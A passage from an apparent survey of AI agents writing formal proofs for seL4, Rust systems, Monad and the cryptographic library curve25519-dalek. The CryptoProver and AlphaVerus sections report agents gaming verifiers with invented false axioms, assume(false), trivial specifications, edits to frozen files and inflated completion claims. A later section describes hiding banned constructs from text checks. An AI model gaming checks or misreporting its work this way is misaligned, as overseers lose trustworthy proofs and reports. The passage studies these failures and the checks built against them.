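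Two of the ten parts in Zhang and colleagues' test concern security directly. The access-control proofs show limits on which data a program can change and which rights it can gain, and the confidentiality proofs show limits on what information can flow between parts of the system. The model proved 47 of 84 access-control theorems and 101 of 233 confidentiality theorems, or 47% overall, compared with 56% for the other eight parts of the test.

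The model did worse on the theorems that connect seL4's specification to its C code, proving only 13 of 46. This matters for security because, without that connection, a theorem about the specification doesn't guarantee anything about the running kernel.

The seL4 proofs are public, so a model might have memorised some of them. Zhang and colleagues found that 94% of their model's proofs differed from the human ones. In one example from He and colleagues, the human proof is a single line that relies on specialised lemmas, while their system's proof takes 29 steps and uses none of those lemmas. Memorisation therefore can't explain most of the results. The example also suggests that some machine-written proofs will be harder to maintain, because more steps can break when the code changes.

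*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving all of seL4 with a current agent would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. The project has about 70,000 proof goals, or 140,000 counting older versions, and the estimate uses $12.60 per goal, the average cost of the AxProverBase agent on other benchmarks. The total comes to $45,000 to $90,000 for each of the 20 person-years that the original proof took. The estimate assumes that the agent succeeds on every goal at that average cost and that people have already stated all the goals.

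### Rust systems

AutoVerus was an early AI system for writing proofs in Verus, which checks Rust programs. According to *RAG-Verus* (2025), it solved nearly all of VerusBench, a set of 150 small programs. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) then introduced a harder test built from eight real Rust projects, including an operating system, a memory allocator and storage software. Each of its 849 tasks is to prove one function or lemma, given the contracts and definitions the task depends on but with all proofs removed. AutoVerus, running on the 2025 model o4-mini, solved only 20%.

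Yang and colleagues compared VeruSAGE, an agent designed to build proofs, with a general coding agent that had access to Verus. According to *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026), VeruSAGE reads the verifier's error, picks one of 35 repair actions, such as adding a lemma, and has a specialised sub-agent write the patch.

| Model | VeruSAGE | General coding agent | Average cost per task, general agent |
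|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41% | 17% | $0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 50% | $1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 64% | $6.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67% | 81% | $5.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not tested | 94% | $13.70 |

The specialised design helped the weaker models and held back the stronger ones. This may be partly because the researchers stopped VeruSAGE after 20 minutes or 20 steps, while the general agent could decide when to finish. But Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern on seL4, where their system proved 85 of the 100 easiest theorems with GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 69 with the more capable GPT-4.1. They suspect that their detailed prompt kept the better model from following its own approach.

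Opus 4.5's result is unlikely to come from memory. It solved 93% of the 157 tasks from Atmosphere, an operating system whose code was not public when the researchers tested the models. Models also completed 33 proofs that the human experts on an operating-system project had not yet finished. Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, so current models may score higher.

The 94% figure depends on help from human experts, who had already split the difficult proofs into lemmas. Yang and colleagues gave the models the statements of these lemmas to use without proof. They also ran the 460 tasks that had such lemmas with the lemmas removed. Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 92% to 87%, and Sonnet 4.5's from 71% to 57%. The harder version cost an average of $52 per task with Opus 4.5. On the most difficult project, a controller for the server-management system Kubernetes, Opus 4.5 proved 41% of the tasks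 without the lemmas, at an average of $96 each.

VeruSAGE-Bench puts everything a proof depends on in one file, whereas KVerus has to find those dependencies in the repository, which is closer to everyday work. Ant Group, where most of KVerus's developers work, reports that KVerus solved 51.0% of tasks that depend on several files, compared with 4.5% for a model that was only prompted repeatedly. On single-file benchmarks, KVerus solved 80.2% of tasks, compared with 56.9% for AutoVerus, and used less than half as many tokens.

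KVerus also verified 23 functions in the memory-management code of Asterinas, an operating-system kernel written in Rust, and wrote 1,387 lines of proof. The kernel's developers reviewed and accepted the proofs, which now make up 21% of the proof code in that part of the kernel. People had to correct some wrong specifications and tidy some of the proofs. They also have to keep the proofs working as Verus changes, since the team had to adapt its code to new versions eight times in six months.

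### Short programs and large systems

In *vericoding*, a model receives a formal specification and must write both the program and its proof. The September 2025 paper *A benchmark for vericoding* tested nine models on short programs in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and the results varied widely by language. At least one model completed 96.8% of 782 existing Dafny programs that lacked their proof annotations. On 157 problems from VERINA, the figure was 87.3% in Dafny and 46.8% in Verus. On 4,006 Lean tasks, it was 41.8%.

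Such scores can change quickly. In 2025, the best systems completed only one problem on the CLEVER benchmark. The first version of *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso et al., 2026) reported that Claude Code proved programs correct for 87.5% of the CLEVER problems with a correct reference specification. The current version covers three agents, the best of which reached 92.3%. On the whole task, from English description to verified program, the best agent succeeded on 96.2% of the problems whose premises were sound.

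Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, report success on all 164 problems of HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. People guided the work, an AI auditor made the final judgment, and two problems needed extra repairs. The result shows that verified solutions to all the problems are achievable, but not that an agent would find them without help.

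These benchmarks test only part of what a large system requires. Yang and colleagues compared their tasks with VerusBench:

| Average per task | VerusBench | VeruSAGE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of specification | 8 | 498 |
| Lines of proof | 11 | 54 |
| Loops | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| Helper lemmas | 0.07 | 2.6 |

Finding a loop invariant is most of the work of verifying a short program. System code contains few loops, so verifying it depends instead on reading long specifications and breaking a goal into lemmas.

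Even the tests on real systems leave out much of the work. In the seL4 and Rust experiments, models tried to prove statements that people had already chosen and, in most cases, already proved. In a new project, people must first work out what to prove, as the seL4 team had to do with its invariants. An agent that can prove an invariant someone else wrote may still be unable to come up with it.

A high average success rate can also hide the gaps that matter most. If a system needs 100 proofs and each succeeds independently 94% of the time, all of them succeed about one time in 500. This is only an illustration, because real failures aren't independent and people can finish the remaining proofs. But the proofs left over are usually the difficult ones, and a security guarantee may depend on them.

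*Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must verify whole Lean repositories, counts a repository only if the agent proves every specification, because easy specifications can inflate a partial score. When the agent has also written the code, the code may violate any specification left unproved.

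## What a failed proof attempt reveals

When an agent can't finish a proof, it may have found a bug, or it may have failed to prove something true. According to *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (2026), the most common cause is that the code is wrong. The specification can also be wrong. Otherwise, the code meets its specification but the prover can't show it, because a hint such as a loop invariant is missing or the problem is too hard.

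### Stuck goals in Echo

Suppose an agent tries to prove that the faulty Echo keeps other users' data confidential. It takes two pools *p* and *q* of equal length that agree on the first *m* bytes, and must show that the two replies are equal. If *n* is larger than the pool, both replies are empty and there is nothing left to prove. Otherwise, the replies must match at every position *i* below *n*. All the agent knows about the contents of the pools is that they agree below *m*, so it applies that fact and gets stuck:

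```
known:     p[0..m] = q[0..m]
           m ≤ length(p),  n ≤ length(p),  i < n
to prove:  i < m
```

The goal would follow from *n* ≤ *m*, but nothing in the program guarantees that. This unproved condition is the missing length check, and the agent needed no knowledge of attacks to find it. If the programmer adds `if n > m: return empty`, *n* ≤ *m* becomes a known fact and simple arithmetic finishes the proof.

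The stuck goal shows which fact is missing but not where it should come from. Here the code has to establish it, because an untrusted party chooses *n* and can ignore a precondition.

A goal can also be unprovable because of a bad step earlier in the proof. ProofCoder's model reached the unprovable goal *j* < *i* while proving a true lemma, and had to go back and split the proof into cases. So the agent should test the original claim before it concludes that Echo is at fault. In this case, Bob's request gives different replies on two pools that differ only in Alice's PIN, so the claim is false.

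Suppose the agent now tries to prove that the repaired Echo satisfies out = pool[0..m]. It gets stuck again when *n* > *m*, because it must show that an empty reply equals the client's bytes. Bob's request is a counterexample, but this time the contract is wrong, because RFC 6520 requires the server to discard the request. A counterexample shows that the code and specification disagree, and someone has to consult another source to decide which is right.

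A weak invariant can produce a misleading counterexample. If the invariant of the correct Echo lacks *i* ≤ *m*, the verifier's goal is false at *i* = 5 and *m* = 4, although the loop never reaches those values. Echo returns the right four bytes when run on a four-byte message, which suggests that the fault is in the invariant. *Combining Tests and Proofs* recommends this kind of check, which turns a failed proof into a test that a programmer can run.

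### Proving that a claim is false

Searching for a counterexample is usually the way to investigate a stuck goal that takes the least effort. Isabelle has Nitpick for this, and Lean has Plausible. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) reports that such tools struggle with mathematical statements, and trains language models to do the search instead. To refute "P(*x*) holds for every *x*", the model finds one value *x\** and proves ¬P(*x\**). The proof assistant then checks the refutation as strictly as a proof.

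Models can propose bad counterexamples, so some systems limit what the model contributes. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) describes Trivet, which checks whether optimised code still behaves like the original. When Trivet tries to prove that it doesn't, the model only suggests input values and integer widths, and an ordinary program builds the Lean proof from them. If Lean rejects the proof, the model receives the errors and tries again, up to five times.

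*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) can prove that code violates its specification on a whole class of inputs at once. It negates the postcondition, has a model describe inputs that should violate the specification, and adds that description as a precondition. The system must then prove that the code gives a wrong result on every such input. It also checks that the postcondition "false" can't be proved, because such a proof would mean that the model had described inputs that can't occur, and every statement about them would be true.

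Failure to find a counterexample is weak evidence that code is correct. *Neuro-Formal Verification* also uses a bounded model checker, which explores every execution up to a fixed number of loop passes. If the checker finds no violation, the system abstains instead of calling the code correct. Failing to prove a statement is also weak evidence that it is false. The prompt for *h1* (2026), a theorem prover for Lean, describes "I cannot prove it, so it must be false" as a fallacy and allows the model to switch to a disproof only if it has a concrete counterexample or a rigorous proof of the negation.

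Some provers make the diagnosis easier by reporting how they failed. *Agentic Specification Generator for Move Programs* (2025) uses a verifier for the smart-contract language Move that can return a counterexample, a timeout or a compilation error. A counterexample suggests a real disagreement between the code and the specification, while a timeout is inconclusive. But the system responds to all three by having the model rewrite the specification. This makes sense if the code is known to be correct, but if the code has a bug, the rewritten specification could permit it, as happened with some of the faulty contest programs.

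### Failures with no bug behind them

A proof attempt can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the program. In the Rocq experiments by Yang and colleagues, models often failed to prove specifications known to be correct. In one case, a model wrote a script with one part for each of three subgoals, but Rocq had already solved two of them automatically, so it rejected the script.

Fan and colleagues counted 1,652 errors in 354 failed verifications with VeriFast. Of the 61 that concerned loop invariants, about a quarter came from invariants that were too weak, a fifth from invariants that were too strong, and another fifth from missing invariants.

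Even a finished proof can start failing. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes a proof about moving data securely between memory buffers, written seven years earlier in SPARK, a language designed for verification. The code is still correct, but the latest prover can't prove it because its search strategy has changed. The usual remedy is to allow more time and add assertions to guide the prover, which Ochem expected to take several days and handed to an AI agent. (Ochem works for AdaCore, which develops SPARK tools.)

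Retrying with a larger budget is reasonable when nobody can find a counterexample. A successful proof settles the question, but another failure leaves the cause unknown. The prover in *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) has a model judge whether each new goal still looks provable. These judgments help the prover abandon dead ends, but they can be wrong.

### Bugs in the Monad blockchain

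Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, compared ordinary AI review with work on a formal statement, using bugs from its own system. Monad agrees on the order of transactions before executing them, so it uses a balance about three blocks old to decide whether a sender can pay a transaction's fee. To stop the sender from spending the money in the meantime, it reserves 10 MON, Monad's currency, in each account for fees. A transaction that can't pay its fee halts the chain, so the main theorem is that any accepted transaction can pay when it runs.

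The original design checked the reserve only for the account that sent a transaction. But an account can authorise a smart contract to act for it, so a transaction from Bob could trigger a contract that emptied Alice's account. She might then be unable to pay for her next transaction, which had already been accepted. The proof requires that nothing takes Alice's balance below the reserve, but the design guaranteed this only for transactions she sent herself. Category Labs found the gap in July 2025, before anyone had implemented the design, while modelling it and writing the proof by hand in Rocq. Claude Opus 4.8 missed the gap when reviewing the same document in June 2026, though it found a different bug that may be subtler.

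| Bug | Ordinary AI review | Work on a formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve check covers only the sender | Opus 4.8 missed it | People found it while writing a proof |
| Change to an account's reserve takes effect at the wrong time | Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it; GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 found it | Opus 4.6 found it while attempting a proof; Gemini found it by reading a proof of an older design |
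| Parallel execution relies on an outdated balance | Opus 4.8 missed it in repeated trials | Opus 4.8 found it when asked for a counterexample |
| C++ code reads past the end of an array into the next one | Opus 4.8 missed it | Category Labs found it while proving the code |

The outdated-balance bug shows why the wording of the request matters. It had crashed one node on a test network, and Category Labs fixed it before the main launch. When Claude received the C++ code and the design document, it reported only an invalid bug. When given a formal specification and asked for a detailed proof sketch, it wrote a bogus one. It found the bug in the same conversation when asked for a counterexample. Informal proofs exposed all 21 of the old bugs in Anthropic's benchmark when the model knew the rule, but the bogus proof sketch failed to reveal this one.

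Category Labs says agents often spend days trying to prove a false property, yet find a counterexample immediately when asked for one. It now writes the formal statement, asks for counterexamples, fixes the design and asks again before attempting a proof. Its trials are too few to show how much this helps in general. The newer models may also have seen discussions of the older bugs in training, but Category Labs says nobody had previously discussed the last two bugs in the table with Anthropic's models.

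The array bug had a different cause. The function reads two 32-byte slots through a pointer to the first. C++ doesn't define what happens when a pointer is used to read past the end of its array, even if the next slot is adjacent in memory, and compilers may assume that this never happens. In a small example with the same fault, the GCC compiler produced a program that returned 123 from a memory location that actually held 0. Claude missed the bug even when asked to look for undefined behaviour. The proof attempt exposed it because every memory access had to be justified by the rules of the language, and this one couldn't be.

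Category Labs has proved the theorem about fees for a model of the design and proved that the C++ function enforcing the reserve matches the model. It has not yet verified the Rust code that accepts transactions. The proof also assumes seven properties of how Monad executes transactions.

The theorem also left out properties that users care about. Monad cancelled some transactions unnecessarily. If Alice's transaction called an untrusted account, that account could make her whole transaction fail by overspending its own balance. Neither problem contradicts the theorem, because a cancelled transaction can still pay its fee. Trying to prove a theorem about fees would therefore not have revealed either problem.

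### A weaker form of secrecy

Succinct, a company that builds cryptographic proof software, found an error in a claim rather than in code. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes formalising the main theorems behind VEIL, a tool that adds zero-knowledge to existing proof systems. A zero-knowledge protocol convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. To prove that a protocol keeps the secret hidden, cryptographers usually construct a simulator, which produces fake conversations without knowing the secret. If nobody can tell these from real ones, the real ones reveal nothing about the secret.

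Let R(*t*) be the probability that a real conversation is *t*, and S(*t*) the probability that the simulator produces it. Perfect zero-knowledge requires R(*t*) = S(*t*) for every *t*. Statistical zero-knowledge allows a negligible difference, measured by ½ Σ |R(*t*) − S(*t*)|. A proof of the perfect version must fail if R and S differ on even one extremely rare conversation.

The VEIL paper, whose 30 pages of mathematics had not been peer-reviewed, claimed that one of its protocols was perfectly zero-knowledge. The Lean formalisation, written mostly by Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, showed that it was only statistically zero-knowledge, against a verifier that follows the rules. According to Dalal, the error doesn't affect practical implementations, which replace the verifier's random choices with the output of a hash function.

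Other errors were in the Lean definitions. Claude sometimes turned "for every *x* there is a *y*" into "there is a *y* that works for every *x*". This is usually a stronger claim, so a proof attempt can fail even when the intended claim is true. Claude also defined dishonest provers who remembered less than a real attacker would. That makes a security theorem easier to prove, so attempting the proof doesn't reveal the error. People found most of these problems by comparing the Lean with the English on an audit page that Claude had built.

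The work took one to two times as long as writing the paper, compared with about ten times for a typical formalisation by experts. Most of the human effort went into the definitions and theorem statements, which Dalal now recommends writing by hand. The result is strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but Dalal doesn't consider it a substitute for peer review. It also doesn't cover the software that implements the paper's mathematics.

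### From Rust to Lean

Proofs about real code also leave true goals that the AI can't prove. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) applied two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, to parts of the cryptographic libraries Plonky3 and RISC Zero. Tools translate the Rust code into Lean, people state what the code should compute, and the provers or people write the proofs.

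One function determines how far to shrink a problem in each round of a cryptographic test by returning the smallest of up to three limits. The researchers stated six theorems about it, and Aleph proved two in February 2026. To show that the result never exceeds the maximum allowed, Aleph first proved two small lemmas, that a sequence of steps succeeds only if every step succeeds and that the smaller of *a* and *b* is at most *b*. It then worked through the function's checked subtractions until only the final choice remained.

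The other four theorems still had placeholders instead of proofs when the report appeared in May. That isn't evidence against the code, because the researchers were waiting for another run of Aleph or for someone to finish the proofs by hand.

The AI provers reliably handled lemmas about branches and the order of steps, simple arithmetic, and routine unfolding of the translated code. People had to find loop invariants, choose assumptions about outside interfaces, and direct algebraic proofs that needed carefully chosen lemmas. An example of such algebra is a function that combines two values of a polynomial *f* over a prime field:

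result = (*f*(*x*) + *f*(−*x*) + β · (*f*(*x*) − *f*(−*x*)) · *x*⁻¹) · 2⁻¹

Splitting *f* into even and odd powers gives *f*(*x*) = *e*(*x*²) + *x* · *o*(*x*²). The sum of the two values is 2*e*(*x*²), and their difference divided by *x* is 2*o*(*x*²). The result is *e*(*x*²) + β · *o*(*x*²), a polynomial with about half as many terms. The argument takes a few lines on paper, but a person had to guide the Lean proof that the Rust code computes the polynomial defined in a cryptographic library.

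Klaus and colleagues base this division of labour on two theorems and some informal experiments, and they expect it to shift. Category Labs reports that Codex and Claude have become good at supplying loop invariants for C++ proofs, so it may already have shifted.

Aleph's other theorem shows why a successful proof needs checking too. The researchers describe it as showing that the result never exceeds the distance to the final size. But the Lean statement they print fixes the optional argument for the next input as absent, so the theorem doesn't cover calls that have one. The code is probably right in those cases as well, since it takes the smaller of the two distances, but if a bug appeared only there, the proof would still succeed. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) calls a verifier's acceptance the weakest of three checks on AI-generated proofs. The other two are whether the contract refers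 to the intended specification at all and whether that specification captures what the user wanted.

The pipeline doesn't cover Rust code marked "unsafe". When its tools can't translate a function, the researchers rewrite the mathematical core in simpler Rust and prove that version, as they did for the polynomial function. They consider the two versions equivalent, but the Lean proof covers only the rewritten one. The proofs also depend on the translation being correct. Symbolic Software (2026) found that Hax, one of the translation tools, treats integer overflow as an error, as Rust's debug builds do, while release builds wrap around to a wrong number without reporting an error. Klaus and colleagues use Hax only for simple functions with bounded loops, where they consider its translation reliable.

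## Proving a whole library and rejecting false proofs

Klaus and colleagues proved individual functions from cryptographic libraries, and people wrote every theorem statement. Proving a complete library takes many more statements, which link the library's guarantees to users with its internal arithmetic. An agent that wrote both the statements and the proofs could save far more labour, but it would also have new ways to produce a proof that the verifier accepts and that establishes nothing.

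*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, in which an agent writes both. Its main subject is curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography, which builds keys and signatures from arithmetic on the points of a curve. The messaging app Signal uses the library. The agent is Claude Code, and Verus checks its proofs. A Python driver program gives the agent one module at a time and decides whether to accept the result.

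### What people fixed and what the agent wrote

| Part of the verified library | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Executable Rust code | The library's developers |
| Contracts of the public functions | People |
| Definitions that the contracts use, such as what counts as a valid encoding of a point | People |
| Trusted library: Verus's standard library, facts about arithmetic, and axioms | People |
| List of modules and the order in which to prove them | People |
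| Intermediate lemmas and their contracts | The agent |
| All proofs outside the trusted library | The agent |

An axiom is a statement that Verus accepts without proof. The agent could use the axioms in the trusted library but could not add new ones.

For example, the function `compress` encodes a curve point as 32 bytes using a scheme called Ristretto. The agent receives the Rust code, the function's contract, the definition of a Ristretto encoding and the facts about arithmetic. It has to work out which intermediate lemmas connect the code to the contract, state them formally and prove them.

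### Why a weak lemma can't weaken the contract

An agent that writes its own lemmas could make them trivial. This can't weaken the library's public contracts, because other proofs have to use the lemmas. Suppose a public function has precondition Pre and postcondition Post, and its proof uses one lemma with precondition P and postcondition Q. In simplified form, Verus accepts the function only after proving three things:

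1. Pre ⇒ P, so the function may use the lemma.
2. P ⇒ Q, so the lemma is true.
3. Pre ∧ Q ⇒ Post, so the lemma is enough to establish the contract.

Together these proofs give Pre ⇒ Post, whatever P and Q are. If the agent makes Q trivial, the third proof fails. If it chooses a P that nothing can satisfy, the second proof becomes trivial but the first fails. Houdini's contradictory preconditions went unnoticed because no caller had to satisfy them. Here a bad lemma wastes the agent's time but can't weaken the public contract that people wrote.

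The argument fails if the agent avoids one of the three proofs. It could declare the lemma an axiom, which removes the need for the second proof, or leave in Verus's placeholder, `admit()`, which makes Verus accept any goal.

Two lemmas can also rely on each other. Sun and colleagues split a file of 23 lemmas among four agents working in parallel. The agents proved 11 of the lemmas separately, but Verus rejected the combined file because some of the proofs formed a loop with nothing to show that it ended. Verus therefore has to check the whole library at the end, even if every module has already passed.

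### The campaign that reported 97.1%

CryptoProver's first large test was easier in one respect because the agent only had to write proofs. Sun and colleagues took a version of curve25519-dalek that people had already verified and replaced every proof with a placeholder. This left 1,178 open proof obligations. An early version of the driver worked on them in 24 runs, which took 52.2 hours and cost $1,452. The agent then reported that 97.1% of the library's proof obligations were complete.

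The researchers audited the whole library by hand and found that 11 of the proofs rested on axioms the agent had invented. Ten of those axioms were false for some inputs, and the other was true but unproved. Another five proofs worked in their own module but broke proofs elsewhere.

The most extreme invented axiom concerned `compress`. In simplified notation, it was:

```
axiom compress_correct(point, bytes)
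    requires  nothing
    ensures   bytes = compress(point)
```

The axiom applies to any point and any bytes, without requiring them to be related. For one point and two different byte strings *a* and *b*, it gives *a* = compress(point) and *b* = compress(point), so *a* = *b*, which is a contradiction. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so even a faulty `compress` that always returned 32 zeros would verify with this axiom.

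All 11 axioms were flawed because each made a claim about an output without requiring that the output come from the inputs. In one run, the agent "closed" three obligations by putting such axioms in a neighbouring file and calling them from the target. Verus showed no problems in the target module, and the agent treated that as proof of success.

Sixteen bad proofs out of more than a thousand still matter, because a false axiom undermines every proof that relies on it, directly or through other lemmas. The 97.1% figure doesn't show which proofs are affected.

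Fixing the five broken modules cost $4. The researchers asked the agent to prove the 11 axioms as lemmas, and it proved none in 34 rounds, which is unsurprising since ten were false. They then restated each property with its outputs tied to its inputs and started a fresh session, in which the same model proved all 11 for $45.

Sun and colleagues blame long sessions, in which the agent kept rereading its growing notes and its work got worse. Every invented axiom they traced came from such a session. But the successful repair changed the statements as well as starting a new session, so it doesn't show how much the new session helped.

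The agent's prompt prohibited it from weakening the specification, adding axioms or breaking other modules. The driver enforced only the rule about the specification, by checking the text, and that rule held for all 451 rounds. The agent broke the other two, which appeared only in its prompt. This was not a controlled experiment, and the agent may have been less inclined to weaken the specification than to break the other rules. In other early setups, though, the driver did catch an agent weakening a specification.

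### Eight checks

The redesigned driver ignores what the agent reports about its own work. Before each task, it saves a copy of the contracts and the list of axioms where the agent can't edit them. After each round of edits, it runs Verus and then eight checks. In the table, S₀ is the state of the files when the task began, S is the state before the round and S′ is the state after it.

| Check | The round passes only if | What it prevents |
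|---|---|---|
| Placeholder count | a(S′) < a(S), where a counts the placeholders left in the target module | Claiming progress without proving anything |
| New axioms | Ax(S′) ⊆ Ax(S₀), where Ax is the set of axiom names | Inventing an axiom |
| Changed specification | spec(S′) = spec(S₀), byte for byte, for the specification under proof | Weakening the claim |
| Broken neighbours | Verus accepts every file the agent edited, and the area of the library around the target | Proving one module by breaking another |
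| Changed tools | The driver, its tools and Verus's settings are the same in S′ as in S | Tampering with the checker |
| Recovered answers | None of the agent's commands reads source code from the version history | Copying the human proof |
| Frozen files | Edited ∩ Frozen = ∅ | Changing anything outside the task |
| Forbidden constructs | c(S′) ≤ c(S), where c counts uses of `assume` and `external_body` in the files the agent may edit | Avoiding a proof without a placeholder or an axiom |

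Verus treats anything inside `assume` as true. The `external_body` marker makes it accept a function's contract without checking the function's body. The first two checks would not catch either one.

Some of the checks would be weak alone. The check for new axioms compares only names, so an agent could keep an axiom's name and change its statement. In the main run, the researchers prevented this by freezing the files that contain the axioms. The check on the version history looks for commands on a known list, and an agent might find one that isn't on it, so for the main run the researchers removed the original proofs from the machine.

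If the agent adds an axiom, changes the tools or uses a forbidden construct, the driver ends the attempt. If the agent edits a frozen file or a fixed specification, the driver restores the original and lets the agent continue, up to a limit. In one case, Verus had accepted the whole library, but the agent had edited a frozen file to get that result. The driver undid the edit, and in the next round the agent produced a proof that passed every check.

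Before accepting the agent's report that a statement is false, the driver also requires a counterexample that Verus has checked. Without one, it schedules another attempt with a larger budget.

Freezing too much also caused failures. An early version froze the agent's own lemmas after each round, and one run stopped with 47 obligations open. At least two of these were impossible to prove because the agent had written false lemmas. One lemma about Ristretto failed for *x* = 0 and *y* = *p* + 1, where *p* is the prime modulus. *p* + 1 equals 1 modulo *p* but isn't in standard form, which the lemma should have required. The researchers then allowed the agent to correct its own lemmas. By the argument about P and Q, this was safe as long as the public contracts stayed fixed.

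### Results

| Task | Model | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| curve25519-dalek, with CryptoProver | Claude Fable 5 | 11.4 hours | $466.99 | Complete, no errors |
| curve25519-dalek, with CryptoProver | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.3 hours | $856.55 | Complete, no errors |
| curve25519-dalek, with Claude Code alone | Claude Fable 5 | 7.42 hours | $1,117.17 | 5 compiler errors and at least 2 verification errors |
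| ChaCha20, with CryptoProver | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 minutes | $4.14 | Complete, no errors |

For the first result, Sun and colleagues reran Verus in a fresh container, and it verified 2,031 items with no errors. No placeholders remained, the executable code was unchanged, and all 48 axioms had been in the trusted library from the start.

The agent doesn't seem to have reproduced the human proof from memory. It wrote 196 proof functions, compared with 235 in the human version, and 108 of them have no human counterpart. But it had some help from people's earlier work, because the files still contained about 5,800 lines of comments from the verified source. Most were headings or documentation, but three described proof strategies.

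Allowing the solver more effort on the hardest obligation didn't work for either model, and with Fable 5 two checks in a row timed out. Both models succeeded after breaking the proof into smaller lemmas.

The run with Claude Code alone had no driver, no specialised search tools and none of the eight checks. The agent said it had finished, but its last successful checks covered single modules, and it stopped while its check of the whole library was still running. A strong model's claim to have finished is therefore poor evidence that it has. The agent also tried 5 times to fetch material from the network and 38 times to look through the version history, and the sealed container blocked every attempt. Because there was only one run and it lacked all three components, the comparison can't show how much the eight checks contributed.

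ChaCha20 is a cipher that turns a key into a keystream for masking messages. CryptoProver verified a previously unverified implementation from RustCrypto, a collection of Rust libraries. People wrote a formal version of RFC 8439, the standard that defines the cipher, and the agent proved that the code meets it. The proof covers only the portable version of the code, not RustCrypto's faster versions that use special processor instructions.

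In a separate experiment, Opus 4.8 received all the specifications for curve25519-dalek and had to prove everything in it, including the parts of the trusted library that have proofs. It completed 1,430 of 1,433 obligations for $748.02. The human proof leaves eight open, including the three that the model failed to prove.

The style of those proofs may make them hard to maintain. The agent called the solver's automatic reasoning about products of unknowns 409 times, compared with 92 in the human proof. Such calls make proofs shorter, but they can exhaust the solver's limits, and the error message then doesn't identify the step that failed. Ochem's seven-year-old SPARK proof stopped working because the prover's search strategy had changed, and proofs that rely heavily on a solver's search are more likely to break in this way. Sun and colleagues call maintainability an open question.

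### Five months against 11.4 hours

Three people worked on the human proof for five months, according to its developers. This doesn't establish that the agent, which ran for 11.4 hours, was hundreds of times faster. The five months is calendar time, not hours worked, and the agent's running time excludes the work people did beforehand to supply the contracts, the definitions, the trusted library, the division into modules and the order of proof. The human team had to produce much of this material during its own project.

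The figure also excludes the time spent developing the method. The failed campaign alone took 52.2 hours, and people then audited it and designed the checks. A second library would not require all of this work again. Sun and colleagues expect a large reduction in human effort but say that their figures don't measure it.

Both test subjects were also favourable. Curve25519-dalek had a human proof to compare against and was used to tune the prompts and checks. ChaCha20 is small and has a precise public standard. A library with no verified version and no clear standard would be a harder test, because someone would first have to write its contracts.

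### What the proofs leave out

The proofs establish only functional correctness. They don't establish that the contracts are adequate or that the cryptography is secure, and they don't cover timing. A function that multiplies a curve point by a secret number can always return the right answer but take slightly longer for some secrets, so an attacker who measures the time may learn part of the key.

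Correct code can also be part of an insecure system. ChaCha20 must produce the same keystream whenever it receives the same key, starting counter and nonce (a number meant for one use). If an application reuses a nonce with the same key and starting counter, the verified function will correctly repeat the keystream. The KRACK attack caused the same failure in Wi-Fi.

The human project has similar limits. The Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying Dalek Elliptic Curve Cryptography* excludes timing attacks, hardware faults and bugs in unverified dependencies. It also assumes that Verus, the solver Z3 and the Rust compiler are correct. Both proofs concern the Rust source, and a separate project deals with Signal's compiled code.

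### Fake proofs in other systems

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) had a problem similar to CryptoProver's invented axioms. It used a language model to translate Dafny programs into Verus and reused successful translations as examples for the next round. When the researchers switched off the system's filter, the model put `assume(false)` into one program. Verus accepts anything after that line, so the program verified and became an example. Soon the model was putting the line in every program. After the researchers blocked the line, the model turned to trivial specifications and to programs allowed to run forever, which never return a result that could break a postcondition.

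The AlphaVerus filter has three parts. Fixed rules search the text for known tricks. A language model compares each translation with the original. Another model then tries to satisfy the translated specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty list, and if it succeeds, the system discards the translation. The last two parts can miss flaws because they depend on a model to find them. CryptoProver doesn't need these two parts because people set its public contracts, but AlphaVerus does because its model also writes the specifications.

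*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) counts an error as gaming if it allows a proof to succeed when a faithful version would have failed. The invented axioms meet this definition whether or not the model meant to deceive.

A proof can be rejected even when its claim is true. *Vero* allows only Lean's three standard axioms and rejected 368 results for using others. Most of these used a legitimate Lean command that settles a question by running compiled code. The command adds an axiom because Lean's kernel doesn't check the result. In one example, GPT-5.5 used it to show that converting each of 58 numbers to a character and back gives the original number. The claim is true, but the proof requires trust in Lean's compiler.

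Other tricks add no axiom. An agent can redefine "less than or equal to" for decimal numbers so that it always holds, which makes every theorem about order easy. An agent building a shortest-path program for *Vero* defined the function, for the proofs, as whatever answer satisfies the specification, then attached a real algorithm to run in its place. The proofs were true by definition and did not cover the algorithm. The program gave the right answer on 20,440 test graphs, so testing would not have exposed the trick. The benchmark now rejects any solution that attaches separate code in this way.

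Checks that search for forbidden words also need care, because an agent can evade them. Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Verus*, show that it can import `admit` under another name or hide `assume(false)` inside a macro, a shorthand that the compiler expands. *SeVerus* (2026) also searches any helper function that the agent adds. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) bans new imports, because an imported file can redefine a term in the theorem. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) adds a language model that checks whether each accepted proof only appears to establish the statement. This may catch tricks nobody has listed, but a model's reading is weaker evidence than a mechanical check.

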